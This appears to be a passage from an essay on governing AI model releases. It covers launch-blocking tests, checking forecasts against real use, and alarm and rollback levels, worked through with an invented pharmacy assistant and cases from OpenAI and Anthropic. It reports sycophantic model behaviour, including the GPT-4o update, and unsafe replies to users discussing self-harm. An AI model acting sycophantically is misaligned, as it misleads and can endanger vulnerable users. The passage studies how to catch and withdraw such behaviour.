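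Before this episode, the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It then promised to consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect measurements or testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates.

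Giving testers' impressions this much weight could let a vague worry delay a product indefinitely. A reasonable compromise lets an uneasy tester delay the launch for a fixed time, perhaps a week, while the team turns the worry into a test. If a pharmacist at the invented pharmacy thinks the assistant agrees with customers too readily, the team could write 200 prompts in which customers confidently suggest a wrong dose.

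Tests and real use also gave conflicting results when OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the update, reports that 90.1% of replies were safe in long simulated conversations about self-harm with users designed to be difficult. The previous ChatGPT model scored 96.7%, so the share of unsafe replies tripled. In experiments with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. It released the update and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disagreement.

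This evidence was better than in the GPT-4o case because the experiment measured the harm rather than only users' approval. But unsafe replies about self-harm are rare in ordinary use. At GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 per 100,000 replies, OpenAI would need to grade roughly half a million replies from each model for a good chance of noticing a doubling, and the card doesn't give the experiment's size. The average could also hide a problem in long conversations, which thezvi says were involved in every case where models helped bring about terrible outcomes.

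The update also did worse on challenge prompts about sexual content, with safe replies falling from 97.0% to 91.4%. For sexual content, OpenAI added a safeguard intended to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users. A similar safeguard for long conversations about self-harm might have been wise until the company could explain the test result.

### Anthropic's pause

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The pause, which delayed some launches, would last until Anthropic had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful uses, to the standard it thinks more capable models require. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued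 testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The missed criterion concerned the safeguards around the models. That makes sense, because a more capable model can do more damage each time a filter misses something, so the filter used for the last model may not be good enough for the next. But Amodei's announcement of the pause includes no figure for the required standard and no end date, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic ends the pause too early.

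Johnson's article treats the pause as part of a separate decision to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage on that delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. One commenter asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend the time on later training stages. Another replied that someone would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

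A pause on releases is easier to verify, because anyone can see whether new models appear. Outsiders still can't tell whether any models would have been ready for release without the pause. The evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture who now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic may be able to check this.

### Comparing real use with the forecast

After a release, the team should repeat its measurement on a random sample of real conversations. It should use the same grader, written rules and unit of counting as before; otherwise, a change in method could look like a change in the assistant.

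If the observed encounter rate differs from the forecast, the next step is to find out why. Suppose the invented pharmacy expects three wrong doses a month and finds six. Customers may be asking twice as many dosing questions, or the assistant may be getting twice as large a share of them wrong. The target needs to be stricter if customers are asking more questions, whereas the assistant needs fixing if its failure rate has risen.

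OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare the forecasts with the rates in real use. In the GPT-5.6 card, it promised to prioritize making such comparisons possible in future.

The safety section of the August card doesn't check July's forecast for Sol. The Astra card's section on safe completions reports results on challenge prompts but doesn't return to the forecast either. The model safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, include challenging prompts but no comparison with earlier forecasts. Readers therefore can't tell from these sections whether sexual content reached 0.07%. OpenAI also had little time to collect evidence, because it replaced the July version of Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations after four weeks.

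A team can reduce this problem by storing the replies from its simulation, where privacy rules allow, as well as the scores. When the grader changes, the team can score both the old replies and the real ones with the new grader. Rescoring doesn't correct for changes in how the simulation generates replies, so the team should also run the old and new simulations side by side for a while.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on fixed test prompts fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users. The agreement is encouraging, although the first result measures how sycophantic the replies are and the second measures how often sycophancy occurs. The traffic figures are also preliminary, so they can't show whether the improvement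 lasted after the full launch. Nor can they be compared with a target without absolute rates. A fall of 75% could mean from 8% to 2%, or from 0.4% to 0.1%.

The team should track triggers as well as failures. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that share doubled and the conditional failure rate stayed the same, twice as many people in distress would receive a bad reply. The product could also cause part of such a rise, for example if a sycophantic model encouraged users' delusions.

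Developers can also discover mistakes in their original tests after launch. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. If a correction like this means a system no longer meets a target, the reviewers should reopen the launch decision.

### Alarm and rollback levels

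Before launch, the team should set an alarm level, the number of failures at which it will investigate, and a rollback level, at which it will withdraw the feature immediately and discuss the decision afterwards. The invented pharmacy sets the following levels for 10% of traffic, assuming the assistant has passed its longer dosing test and now answers dosing questions.

| Failure mode | Triggers a month | Expected failures | Alarm | Rollback |
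|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: insulting replies | 2,000 | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| B: wrong dosage advice | 4,000 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| C: unsafe replies to suicidal users | 100 | Fewer than 1 | 1 | 2 |

The levels for wrong doses use the full-launch target of 0.25%, because the looser target of 2.5% would protect the budget but not the individual customer. If the assistant's true rate is the measured 0.083%, chance alone will set off the alarm in about 5% of months. The count will reach the rollback level in about 5% of months if the true rate is 0.25%, and in about 84% if it is 0.5%. The team acts as soon as the running count reaches a level, rather than at the end of the month.

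If the pharmacy waited for statistical certainty about unsafe replies to suicidal customers, more of them would come to harm. An assistant that just meets its target of 0.5% will produce two or more unsafe replies in about 9% of months, and the pharmacy accepts withdrawing it unnecessarily that often. These levels only work if the team finds the failures, so clinicians also need to read a sample of conversations the grader didn't flag.

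A month with between 5 and 15 wrong doses would neither show that the assistant meets its target nor justify a rollback. The pharmacy would then keep the assistant at 10% of traffic and investigate any alarm. Without the approval's end date, this undecided state could continue for years.

Rollback also has to be quick. OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a faulty update could affect a very large number of people within a few days.

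The hypothetical pharmacy should practise a rollback before launch. It also has to keep enough staff to take over its chats, because a suicidal customer who finds the chat window closed may not look for help elsewhere. Dismissing the chat staff to save money would make the assistant much harder to withdraw later.

### Revising the targets

Real use will show that some of the numbers used to set the targets were wrong. Suppose 6% of conversations with the assistant involve a dosing question, compared with 4% in the staffed service. A full launch would then bring 60,000 such questions a month, and the target for wrong doses would fall from 0.25% to about 0.17%. The assistant would have to meet the new target before the pharmacy expanded the launch.

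The team can also loosen a target if new evidence shows that customers ask about doses less often than expected. It should apply the same standard of evidence to loosening a target as to tightening it, since people tend to look harder for mistakes in a number that blocks their launch. Someone outside the product team should approve each revision and record which measurement changed.

### Deadlines, competitors and repeated exceptions

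Safety concerns often come up when a delay is most inconvenient. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team worried that, without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create biological weapons. Anthropic was trying to keep pace with competitors rushing out their own models.

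A company can still stop a launch at a late stage. Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that OpenAI withdrew the planned release of GPT-6.1 in September 2026. But stopping is easier if the company hasn't announced a date, signed contracts that depend on the launch or bought advertising. The invented pharmacy should hold its review early enough to fix a fault and run another test before the planned release, and should promise customers nothing until then.

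Competition makes every delay matter more. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the essay itself, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom on safety. But Amodei argues that a company can also start a "Race to the Top", because recruits, and sometimes customers and the media, reward responsible practices and rivals then copy them.

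Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This suggests that investors don't always punish caution, but one day's share price is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a company without Anthropic's lead.

Repeated exceptions can weaken a target without anyone deciding to change it. When OpenAI released GPT-5, its main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on challenge prompts in two categories, threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual outputs and judged them to be of low severity, which is a relevant reason for an exception. For the hate speech, OpenAI noted that its o4-mini model performed similarly. This is a weaker reason, because any company that has released one poor model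 could use the same comparison to justify releasing another. OpenAI promised improvements in both categories.

Precedents, which Google's early review process used, make decisions more consistent but can also lead reviewers to repeat an exception. The invented pharmacy's written exceptions therefore don't count as precedents. The board sees a list of all current exceptions, with the extra injuries each could cause, so it can judge their combined effect. If a manager asks for a second exception to the same target, the pharmacy withdraws the feature until the assistant passes or the board openly changes the budget.
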